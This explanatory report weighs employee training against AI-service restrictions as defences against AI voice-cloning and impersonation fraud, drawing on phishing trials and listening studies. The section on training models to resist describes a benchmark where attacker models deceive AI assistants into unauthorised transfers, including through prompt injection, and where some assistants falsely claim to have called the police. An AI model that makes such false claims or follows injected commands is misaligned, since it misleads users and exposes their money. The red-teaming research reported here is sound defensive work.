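# Training People or Restricting AI Models: What Protects Against AI Impersonation Fraud

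## How AI impersonation fraud works and where it can be stopped

In AI impersonation fraud, a criminal uses generative AI to pose as someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, a boss or a government official. The AI may write the messages, copy the person's voice, or both. The criminal usually wants money, but sometimes wants a password or document that leads to money later. This fraud is a form of social engineering, the much older practice of deceiving people into handing over money, access or information rather than breaking into a system.

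Defenders can try to stop AI impersonation fraud at several points. They can train people to notice the deception. They can also restrict AI systems so that the systems refuse to write scams, copy a voice only with its owner's consent, or mark whatever they generate. Banks, phone companies and employers can add checks that work even when the victim believes the impersonator.

Phishing, a term that comes from email, is sending deceptive messages to many people, and spear phishing is tailoring the message to one person. Phishing by text message is called smishing, and phishing by telephone or voice message is called voice phishing, or vishing. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes criminals who have used both smishing and vishing since at least 2023. Some of them used a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that sounds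 like a particular real person and is usually built from a short recording.

### One attack, step by step

In this invented example, Ruth pays the invoices at a furniture importer, and Martin is her finance director. The attack on them is also invented, but real criminals use all of its parts. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, divides such an attack into eight stages, but five are enough here.

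The attackers first gather information about their targets. They get a sample of Martin's voice from a recorded conference talk. They find the name of a supplier, Ruth's direct line and the fact that Martin is abroad this week on the company website and a few social media pages. Families are no harder to research. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes scammers taking voice samples from videos on Instagram and TikTok. People can do little to prevent this step except post less.

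Next, the attackers clone the voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a cloning program as having two parts, an encoder that extracts the essential features of the voice from a recording and a decoder that applies them to any text the attackers type. Sources differ on how much recording this takes. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) puts it at under 30 seconds, while the security firm McAfee, whose tests Arshad cites, got an 85% match from three seconds. Meanwhile, a language model drafts what "Martin" will say.

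An AI company can intervene at this stage with refusals and consent checks. In a refusal, the model does not produce what a user asked for, because of its training or a filter around it. In a consent check, a voice-cloning service tries to confirm that the voice's owner has agreed to the copy, sometimes only by asking the user to tick a box. The consent check probably matters more for speech, because the words alone may not reveal the fraud. "Please pay this invoice before five" is an ordinary thing for a finance director to say. Neither measure constrains someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and use without the developer's supervision.

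The attackers then call Ruth over an internet telephone line, which her email filters don't screen. Criminals who want to reach many people use SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards, place calls and texts cheaply and hide their origin. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's report on cybercrime, describes one network with at least 1,200 of these devices and 40,000 cards.

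Defences at the delivery step try to expose the audio as synthetic. A watermark is a signal hidden in generated content that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it has changed. Other detectors look for traces of synthesis without relying on anything the generator added. All of these checks have to run during the call, but Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, point out that most detection techniques do not work while a call is in progress. Some tools do work live. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one winner of a contest it ran evaluates incoming calls in two-second chunks, but someone would have to install the tool on Ruth's line before the call.

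A caller using Martin's voice tells Ruth that he is about to board a plane and that a supplier will halt a shipment unless the firm pays $50,000 into a new account today. He asks her not to mention the deal in the office because it is confidential. Scammers typically use authority, urgency and secrecy, which together leave the victim less time and fewer ways to check. Ashraf calls this decision compression. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes an alleged $129 million scheme in which the cloned chief executive referred employees to outside lawyers, whom the same gang was also impersonating.

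Training acts at this moment of persuasion. Much of it is simulated phishing, in which an employer sends staff a harmless fake message. The failure rate is the share of recipients who click the link, and embedded training is teaching that appears on screen as soon as they click. How many warning signs a trained person can notice depends on the script. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) studies software that forecasts where a phone call is heading. One of its examples is a fake customer-service call that moves from small talk to a coupon, then an app, then a 5-yuan "verification" payment. The software gives a warning while the conversation is still about coupons. In another example, a kidnapping fraud, the caller demands a ransom of 1,000,000 yuan in his opening lines, and the software misses it. A person trained to listen for a build-up would presumably have the same trouble.

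If Ruth believes the call, she can still make a call-back check, confirming the request with Martin through a number or channel she already knows. The FBI recommends a version of this, along with a secret word for families. Her employer may require a second signature, and her bank may hold a large payment to a new account. None of these requires anyone to judge the voice. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* cites an example from the indictment in the $129 million case. An employee at a New York investment bank authorised a wire, and the back office stopped it. After the money leaves, the chances of recovering it fall quickly. Europol describes launderers moving money between cryptocurrencies' separate ledgers, which makes it much harder to trace.

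### A chain model of expected loss

The FTC's *Voice Cloning Challenge Rules* asked contestants for ideas at any of three points: keeping unauthorised users away from cloning software, detecting clones in real time, and checking audio after the fact. All three concern the voice. Ruth and her bank are missing, and a comparison of training with restrictions on AI needs them in the same picture. A simple product does that:

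expected loss = attempts × share that get past the AI service × share delivered × share of targets who comply × average loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The first covers phishing and business email compromise (fraud by email in the name of a colleague or supplier). Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage. In their estimates, AI helped attackers with both the quantity and the quality of attacks, and no single factor accounted for most of the extra risk from AI.

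In the five-part version, refusals and consent checks lower the share of attempts that get past the AI service. Detectors and call-blocking lower the share delivered. Training and call-back checks lower the share of targets who comply, and banks lower the average loss by freezing or recovering payments. Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one halves the total loss.

Every number in the following table is invented. In the starting case, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts, AI services block none of them, half of the calls are delivered, 2% of targets comply, and each target who complies loses $50,000.

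| Case (invented numbers) | Expected victims | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | $500,000 |
| Training cuts compliance from 2% to 1.6% | 8 | $400,000 |
| AI services block 60% of attempts, with no way round | 4 | $200,000 |
| The same block, but nine in ten blocked attackers switch to an equally good open-weight model | 9.4 | $470,000 |
| The same switch, but to a worse model that persuades only 1% of targets | 6.7 | $335,000 |
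| Call-back checks stop 70% of the payments that staff would have made | 3 | $150,000 |

A defence only helps if attackers cannot easily get around the step it blocks. If a service blocks a share *b* of attempts and a share *r* of the blocked attackers find an equally good substitute, the loss falls by *b*(1 − *r*). With *b* at 60% and *r* at 90%, a block that looks strong in a test of the service reduces the loss by only 6%. The fifth row shows that even when most attackers find a substitute, a restriction still does some good if the substitute is worse. The quality gap between guarded and unguarded models therefore matters about as much as the refusal rate.

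Criminals can get around restrictions on AI services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious users can bypass safeguards on open-weight models, and Europol describes a dark-web trade in language models without the usual filters. Criminals can also get around defences at other steps. If they fail to deceive Ruth's well-trained firm, they can call another firm instead, so the training helps Ruth without reducing the national total. Ashraf predicts that as call-backs become normal, criminals will start intercepting them and answering in the cloned voice. This is still a hypothesis, and intercepting a call to a number Ruth already has is much harder than switching models.

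Cost is also the reason to look for ways to stop fraud after the content is generated. The *International AI Safety Report*, in its discussion of manipulation, says that distributing content often costs more than making it. If that holds for fraud, making scam scripts more expensive to produce would add little to a criminal's total costs. SIM boxes, by contrast, need hardware and smuggled cards, and Europol thinks police can intercept that physical supply chain.

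The product leaves things out. It treats each target separately, whereas in an office one suspicious employee can warn the rest. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) has a small model of email phishing that captures this. If each of *n* messages has a chance *p* of a click and a chance *q* of a report by a person or a machine, the attacker gets in unnoticed with probability

[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

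Sending more messages makes both a click and a report more likely. In the model, when AI-written messages are as persuasive as human spear phishing, the attacker has about an 84% chance of success with only nine messages. Training could therefore help by getting people to report messages, which raises *q*, even where it barely changes *p*.

### Two meanings of "training models to resist"

Developers can train a model to refuse to help impersonators write a script or copy a voice, which is the main kind of training discussed here. They can also train AI assistants not to be deceived by impersonators. People have begun to let assistants read their messages and make payments, so an attacker who can fool the assistant doesn't need to speak to the user.

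*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as assistants. Each ran a simulated user's payment, shopping and work apps while an attacker, also a language model, posed as someone the user might trust. The attacker could only send messages. An attack succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorised transfer or leaked sensitive information. On the Chinese-language tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. No model verified even a third of the claims that needed checking, and some falsely said they had called the police.

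When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept refining its tactics, the attacker's success rate fell to 38.8%. A safety instruction lowered the rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but it rose to 45% when the attacker also used prompt injection, which is text disguised as a command to the AI. A model can also be good at resisting scams without refusing to scam others. GPT-5.4 was among the hardest models to fool, but it also played the attacker in every test, though only in a simulation with no real victim.

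### What each kind of evidence can show

Most studies measure one stage of the fraud and hold the others constant. Workplace trials of phishing training come closest to a fair test of teaching, because an employer can train some staff, leave others untrained and compare how often each group fails on the job. But these trials measure clicks in emails, and the results may not apply when an employee hears a director's voice on the phone asking for a $50,000 transfer.

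Listening tests measure a narrower skill. Barrington and colleagues played clips averaging about five seconds to paid online volunteers who did not know the speakers. In one of their two studies, the volunteers knew that some voices were synthetic. Ruth has no such warning, but she knows Martin and has a whole conversation to go on, so it is hard to tell whether the results overstate or understate her ability to spot an impostor. Experiments that try AI-made scams on people directly measure compliance, the quantity required for the model, though ethics rules keep the stakes and pressure low.

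Tests of AI services show what a service would produce on the day of the test, but they cannot show what users do after being refused, which is the *r* in the formula above. A model's capabilities also don't show how much criminals use it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that adoption depends on costs and bottlenecks outside the model, and found that adoption among attackers was low at the time. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report* listed phishing and deepfakes among the confirmed criminal uses. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering and had to use hacking tests instead.

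Laboratory tests of watermarks and detectors can show whether a signal survives compression or tampering, but not whether anyone's phone checks for it. Laboratory scores also overstate how well detection works in practice. One study in the *International AI Safety Report* found that detection tools performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks.

Fraud cases and complaint records show which steps real attackers take and what losses they cause. They are a poor measure of how often the fraud happens, because embarrassed victims stay silent, others never learn that the voice was synthetic, and the calls that Ruth's colleagues hung up on leave no record. Records of deployed safeguards fill part of that gap, since a bank or phone company can count what it blocked. But the company usually cannot see whether a blocked caller succeeded elsewhere, and it benefits from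 reporting a large number. Legal and economic arguments address who could prevent the loss most cheaply and who should pay when nobody does. These arguments depend on the other kinds of evidence, above all for an estimate of how many blocked attackers find another way to commit the fraud.

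## Workplace trials of phishing training

Phishing training is the most thoroughly tested way of teaching people to resist impersonators. Many employers must run some kind of training. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, note that US health-privacy law requires it and that European data protection law and payment-card standards encourage or require it.

Recent trials of phishing training on employees doing their ordinary jobs have found anything from a small benefit to some harm. Early studies suggested that the training worked, but many tested laboratory volunteers who had set time aside for the lesson.

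### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month, from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. In the control group, people who clicked the link saw only a "404" error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page. One group got a static page of general tips, and another got an interactive question-and-answer exercise. The last two got versions of the page and the exercise, respectively, tailored to the email they had clicked.

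Training very probably reduced clicks, but only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, the control group clicked about 13.8% of the time, and the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, a relative reduction of roughly 12%. The type of training page hardly mattered, since all four trained groups averaged between 11.9% and 12.2%. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for which email each person received, when it came and how often that person had already failed. In this model, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%).

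The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. A message about enrolling for staff benefits, a subject similar to the vacation policy, fooled only 7.6%. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would see clicks fall by more than 90% without any training. A fall in clicks is therefore weak evidence that training works unless an untrained group received the same emails.

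The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the end of the eight months. Hundreds of people resisted seven emails and fell for the eighth. Embedded training is poorly suited to this pattern because it teaches only the people who have just clicked, about 10% of recipients in a typical simulation. The other 90%, including many who would click later, received no training that month.

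More than half of the visits to training pages ended within ten seconds. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of visits were recorded as lasting zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may explain some of these. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions. They completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to explain the low rate.

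Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than colleagues who got the same kind of training and did not finish. But employees chose whether to finish, and conscientious people may both complete exercises and read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues reply that if conscientiousness alone explained the difference, people who finished a static page should have shown the same advantage, and they did not.

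This reply is only partly convincing. Finishing a static page took one click, while finishing an interactive session meant answering every question, so people who finished the interactive sessions were probably more diligent to begin with. Even if the teaching caused the whole 19%, people finished only about a fifth of the interactive sessions, so the average benefit across everyone who clicks a phishing link would be about 4%.

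Every employee also had to take an annual online course built on material from KnowBe4, a large training vendor. Because nobody was exempt, Ho and colleagues compared people by how long ago they had taken it. If the course taught something that fades, people who had just finished it should have clicked less than people who had finished eleven months earlier. Instead, each additional 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% lower odds of clicking, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison would miss a benefit that never fades, but such a benefit is unlikely because earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes return to their old level within about five months.

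The true effect of training may be a little larger than the trial's 1.7 points, because an unexplained error page could have made some of the control group suspicious. Ho and colleagues also counted only clicks, and someone who follows a link out of curiosity may still refuse to type a password into the page it opens.

### One click among many recipients

An attacker who wants a way into a company usually doesn't need to fool a particular person, because one click among many recipients may be enough. If the clicks are independent, meaning that one person's click makes nobody else's more or less likely, the chance of at least one is the first part of the email-phishing formula given earlier:

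1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to three cases from the trial: the average of the ten emails, the email on which training made the largest proportional difference, and the most persuasive email. The first figure in each pair is for untrained staff and the second for trained staff.

| Email | Click rate | At least one click, 10 recipients | At least one click, 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
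| Average of all ten | 13.76% → 12.04% | 77.3% → 72.3% | 99.94% → 99.84% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.44% → 1.13% | 29.5% → 10.7% | 82.6% → 43.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% → 30.75% | 97.6% → 97.5% | over 99.99% in both |

With ten recipients, training lowers the attacker's chance of getting at least one click on the average email by five percentage points. With fifty, it makes almost no difference, because someone is almost certain to click either way. Training works much better against the login email, but choosing the best of ten results exaggerates the effect, and an attacker can send the vacation email instead. Real clicks are not entirely independent. For example, colleagues warn each other, which would lower all of these figures. When the attacker has a single target, such as the one clerk who pays the invoices, training lowers the chance of a click by the full 12%.

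### Reassurance and reminders

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier and longer trial at a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport, found that training did harm. Over 15 months the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake site, and the other half did not. The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions against 2,155, which is 27% more.

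Reading the page was optional, so the trial does not show that reading about phishing makes people careless. A questionnaire at the end suggests one explanation. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it.

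The same trial also tested warning banners, which reduced clicks. The company put a banner on top of the simulated emails for two-thirds of the employees, chosen at random. The third without banners clicked 3,964 times. The third with a short banner clicked 1,427 times, and a more detailed banner worked about as well. The banners cut clicks by at least 64%, roughly five times the relative effect of training at UC San Diego Health. The effect would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the banners appeared only on simulated emails and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. Banners have an advantage over lessons because people see them while deciding whether to click.

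Three years later, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees who failed a test were sent straight to a training page. Others instead received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group were not told that they had failed.

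Both the training page and the warning emails seemed to help. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group went on to enter their details in all three tests, compared with 0.7% of the training-page group and 1.5% of the warning-email group. These percentages represent about ten, one and two people, so the result is based on small numbers. The warning emails also reduced clicking, but the training page had no statistically significant effect on it.

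Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps by reminding people and that its content adds little. This fits their interviews, in which even employees who had failed at least two of the three tests said the training pages contained nothing new or useful. But an email copied to the boss is a threat as well as a reminder, and the trial does not show which of the two made people careful. Other changes to the training had no measurable effect. Sending it the next day worked about as well as showing it immediately, compulsory training did not help people who failed repeatedly, and promising a box of chocolates to people who reported the fake emails did not make them safer.

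The two trials may have produced different results because a phishing exercise acts as a short-lived reminder. Earlier research cited in the later paper puts its lasting effect at between 10 and 30 days. Such an effect would show up clearly when three emails arrive within six weeks, but would mostly have worn off when eight emails arrive over 15 months. Any false sense of security might last longer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, an employer would have to keep paying for reminders to keep the benefit.

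### Compulsory lessons for everyone

Embedded training may fail only because so few people read it. Rozema and Davis tested this at an American financial technology company by making the lessons compulsory and giving them before the phishing test. About 6,000 employees watched videos about phishing and took a quiz. Another 6,000 did the same and then worked through interactive exercises with sample emails. A control group of 462 got its training only after the study. Each employee received one simulated phishing email within three months of the lessons.

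The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and reported the email 9.7% of the time, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% for the untrained employees. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers detected no additional effect from the interactive exercises.

Still, the paper's title overstates its evidence. The control group had only 462 people, so the margin of error on the difference in click rates is nearly three percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the 1.7 points found at UC San Diego Health, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, even when everyone has taken the lesson.

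Rozema and Davis also graded their emails on the Phish Scale, a measure of difficulty from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An email is rated hard if it contains few visible warning signs and its subject fits the recipient's normal work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. A company can therefore report a lower click rate to its board by sending easier emails.

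In training's favour, its effect was about nine percentage points better on hard emails than on easy ones, where trained people seemed to click slightly more than untrained people. Rozema and Davis consider this result marginal and do not count it as support for training. Their caution seems right, since the comparison divides an already small control group into three. At UC San Diego Health, training made almost no difference against the most persuasive email.

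### Why records of clicks mislead

Most employers have no control group, so they look for improvement in a log of who clicked on which email. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead them. It analyses 192,840 records covering 19,341 employees, from 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. The log is misleading because clicking triggers the training, so the people who receive it were already more likely to click.

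Two simple analyses of the log lead to opposite conclusions. In one, employees who had clicked on an email, and so had seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for employees who had not clicked. This makes the training look useless or harmful, but the employees who had clicked were also more gullible.

The standard correction, comparing each employee only with that employee's own average, also produces a false effect. It makes a click and the training page that follows appear to reduce later clicking by 8.8 percentage points. Suppose an employee clicks on exactly one email in ten, purely by chance. The next email must be one the employee did not click, so clicking appears to fall from the employee's 10% average to zero, even if the training page had no effect.

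Hydari and colleagues used two corrections. The first weights each record so that an employee's past behaviour no longer predicts whether they click and therefore see the training page. The second allows for lasting differences between people, using information such as whether they clicked on the first email they received. A click and its training page raise the chance of clicking on the next email by 7.1 percentage points with both corrections, and by 1.4 points with only the second. The researchers treat these figures as the upper and lower ends of a plausible range.

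They also conclude that 85% to 90% of the repeat clicking in a naive analysis reflects who the employees are and has little to do with how their last click affected them. That share is based on the lower figure and would be about 40% with the upper one. Either way, repeat clickers are largely people who need some protection other than another lesson. This study is also limited because everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the records cannot be used to measure the effect of a click without one.

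The most encouraging recent study has the same problem. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of continuous training for more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies. Employees received up to ten simulated phishing emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months.

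The study had no untrained control group. It compared its results with a single baseline month and with an industry average published by KnowBe4, which sells training. The 31 emails fooled between 0% and 36% of their recipients, so changing which emails were sent could by itself produce a large fall in the share of people fooled. August was also the middle of a compulsory holiday period, when many employees weren't reading their email.

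Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, which they credit to the immediate feedback. Chance would produce a similar figure, because 5.1% of the emails succeeded over the year, and a person with a steady 5.1% risk per email has a 69% chance of avoiding a mistake on the next seven. Better evidence for the programme is that new recruits made up less than a tenth of the staff in hiring periods but about a quarter of the failures. However, newcomers could also fail more often because they do not yet know what a genuine message from the personnel department looks like.

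Training companies rely on the same kind of evidence. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, who admits he is biased, responds to the UC San Diego Health trial. He calls such studies limited and says they never run training the way his company recommends, at least once a month. He says the share of people who click falls from more than 30% to under 5% among KnowBe4's customers.

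His figures cover some 70,000 customers, but they come from comparing each company with its own past, so the effect of training can't be separated from that of easier emails, staff turnover or anything else that changed. UC San Diego Health also sent its simulations monthly, though its main course was annual. A vendor with that many customers could do much to settle the argument by leaving randomly chosen employees untrained for a year.

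*Why Bad Awareness Training Fails*, by Beauceron Security, another vendor, argues more narrowly that the trial discredits only poor training. Ho and colleagues partly agree, since they cannot rule out that a very different approach, such as live instruction tailored to each person's mistakes, would work much better. But that approach would also have to be cheap enough to give to thousands of people, and the training they tested is the kind most large employers buy.

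### What training does change

Training clearly improves what people know. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. It reported effects as *d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. The effect was 0.75 overall and 1.02 for attitudes and knowledge, but only 0.36 for behaviour, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80.

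The interval is too wide to support the authors' conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour, because it includes both no benefit and a large one. The large trials are more informative. The result at UC San Diego Health, converted to the same scale by a standard formula, is a *d* of about 0.06.

Employees forget what they learn in phishing training unless it is refreshed. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that reviewed more than a dozen studies, describes one in which people were still better at recognising fraudulent emails four months after training, but not after six. It also describes a 2019 study of a healthcare organisation that required training for employees who had clicked on at least five of 15 simulated phishing emails. Those employees were still more likely to click than their colleagues afterwards.

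Better training pages might help. The pages at Hydari and colleagues' university varied from one campaign to the next. A click that led to a plain page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 6.2 percentage points. The rise was 1.3 points if the page dealt with the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and almost nothing if the page also urged people to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than pages that did not.

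These results are promising enough to test in a randomised trial, but the university did not assign the pages at random. Each design was paired with particular emails, and there were only 17 campaigns. Longer reading did not help either, as people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were somewhat more likely to click next time than people who left within ten.

The strongest argument for involving employees is that they report suspicious messages. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for doing so, and they kept using it throughout the 15-month study. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and at least 30% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 people in a company receive the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 will report it, and one of the reports will probably arrive within five minutes.

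The reports were accurate 68% of the time. Software sorted most of them, so the company's specialists checked about one and a half emails a day by hand. In five months, the system detected 252 real phishing campaigns.

A modest reporting rate can reduce an attacker's chance of success more than a modest fall in clicks. If each of ten untrained recipients has a 10% chance of reporting the average phishing email from the UC San Diego Health trial, and a single report stops the attack, the attacker's chance of success falls from 77% to 27%. The trial's training alone would lower it only to 72%.

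In practice, a report of a phishing email has to come before the first click. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that drew both clicks and reports, and nine were reported before anyone clicked. The median lead across all 17 was less than half an hour, so a company would need to respond automatically to make use of it.

Whether *training* increases reporting is less certain. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking a link and seeing the page that followed raised reporting of the next email by 0.8 percentage points, from a low base. An easy reporting button and a quick response to reports may matter more than training. Kari Kostiainen, who worked on both of Lain's trials, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies could put less emphasis on testing and tricking their staff, and more on reminders and reporting.

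### From emails to phone calls

All of these trials tested emails, and none used phone calls or cloned voices. If training reduced compliance with fraudulent calls by the same 12%, calls that would have deceived ten people would deceive about nine. The real effect could be larger or smaller. Clicking a link takes a second and causes no immediate loss, whereas a clerk about to send $50,000 has a reason to stop and think. But the caller is pressing her to hurry, and she can't set the conversation aside and reread it as she could an email.

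Employee reports also protect colleagues less well against impersonation calls than against mass phishing emails. When someone reports a mass email, the security team can delete the remaining copies, but a call to one clerk leaves nothing to delete. The clerk's report can still warn colleagues whom the same gang may call next.

The technical measures that work against phishing have a similar gap. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports the researchers' advice to invest in two-factor authentication and in password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct website. These measures protect passwords, but they don't stop an authorised employee from making a payment because she believes her director asked for it. The success of the email banners suggests that a reminder at the right moment might help, such as a prompt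 on the payment form to call the director back, but none of these trials tested that.

These trials also provide little evidence about impersonation of a known boss. No email in Lain and colleagues' later trial was sent in the name of a real employee or manager. For their earlier trial, the company prepared a simulation of "CEO fraud", in which an email is made to look as if it comes from a chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion among the staff.

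## Whether people can hear that a voice is cloned, and be taught to

In experiments, listeners can at best weakly distinguish good voice clones from real voices, and short lessons barely improve their ability. A phone call includes a clue that an email lacks, the caller's voice, so training might protect people better against fraudulent calls than against phishing emails if they could hear, or learn to hear, that a voice was synthetic.

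### Telling clones from real voices

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. They used only two short recordings of each speaker. They then gave each of 604 listeners one of two tasks.

In the identity task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners typically answered "same" about 80% of the time. They typically gave that answer only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" to everything.

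The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated, after hearing two labelled examples of each. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones.

These percentages mix up how well listeners hear a difference and how willing they are to answer "AI". Someone who always answered "AI" would catch every clone and misjudge every real voice. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

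d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of clones listeners call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real voices they call AI. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Listeners with a d′ of 0 cannot tell clones from real voices. If half the clips are cloned, an unbiased listener with a d′ of 1 gets 69% right, and one with a d′ of 3 gets 93% right.

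For the real-or-AI task, the hit rate is 60.8% and the false-alarm rate is 100% − 67.4% = 32.6%:

d′ = z(0.608) − z(0.326) ≈ 0.27 + 0.45 ≈ 0.7

This is an approximation because it starts from group averages. Calculating d′ for each listener and then averaging would probably give a slightly higher figure.

Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading aloud, 77% for clips of people answering a question in their own words, and 83% for clips that combined the two. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This advice is sensible but untested, because the listeners could not talk to the voice. The clones of unscripted answers were also generated from automatic transcripts, which may have left out the original speakers'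 hesitations, whereas a scammer can write hesitations into the script.

### How other experiments compare

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also used ElevenLabs, but found that listeners could barely detect clones. It compared 40 human voices with clones of those voices and with 40 AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. Each experiment had 50 listeners. In the first experiment with clones, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human.

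In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran the largest listening test so far, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements of real speech and of fakes from 138 systems. They repeated the design of a 2021 study, so the results can be compared over time. The table gives approximate d′ values for all three sets of results, calculated the same way.

| Voices | Fakes called AI | Real voices called real | d′ |
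|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, first test | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, second test | 30% | 72% | 0.06 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices, first test | 59% | 81% | 1.11 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices, second test | 61% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 2021 listening game, 13 systems | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 |
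| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial services only | 61.3% | 64.1% | 0.65 |

Lavan and colleagues' own d′ figures, averaged over individual listeners, are close to these except for generic voices in the second test. There they report 2.93, which does not fit the answers they describe.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.1 for clones probably comes from how Lavan and colleagues prepared the clips. They gave the cloning service about four minutes of speech per person and regenerated any clip with an obvious fault. They also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from the real and synthetic recordings, which took away some differences that listeners might have used. A criminal leaving a voicemail can also regenerate faulty clips, but one who generates speech during a live call has less chance to do so.

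After 2021, accuracy on fakes hardly changed, while accuracy on real voices fell by almost nine points. Müller and Choong interpret this as a loss of trust in real speech and think people are no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis. The fall in d′ suggests that people did get worse at it. If players had only become readier to answer "AI", they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They still caught only 71%, so the newer fakes must also have been harder to detect. Both changes matter for fraud, since a suspicious listener who can't hear the difference will also doubt genuine callers.

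Only one of these experiments used scam scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize frauds, half spoken by actors and half by AI. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as worse than guessing.

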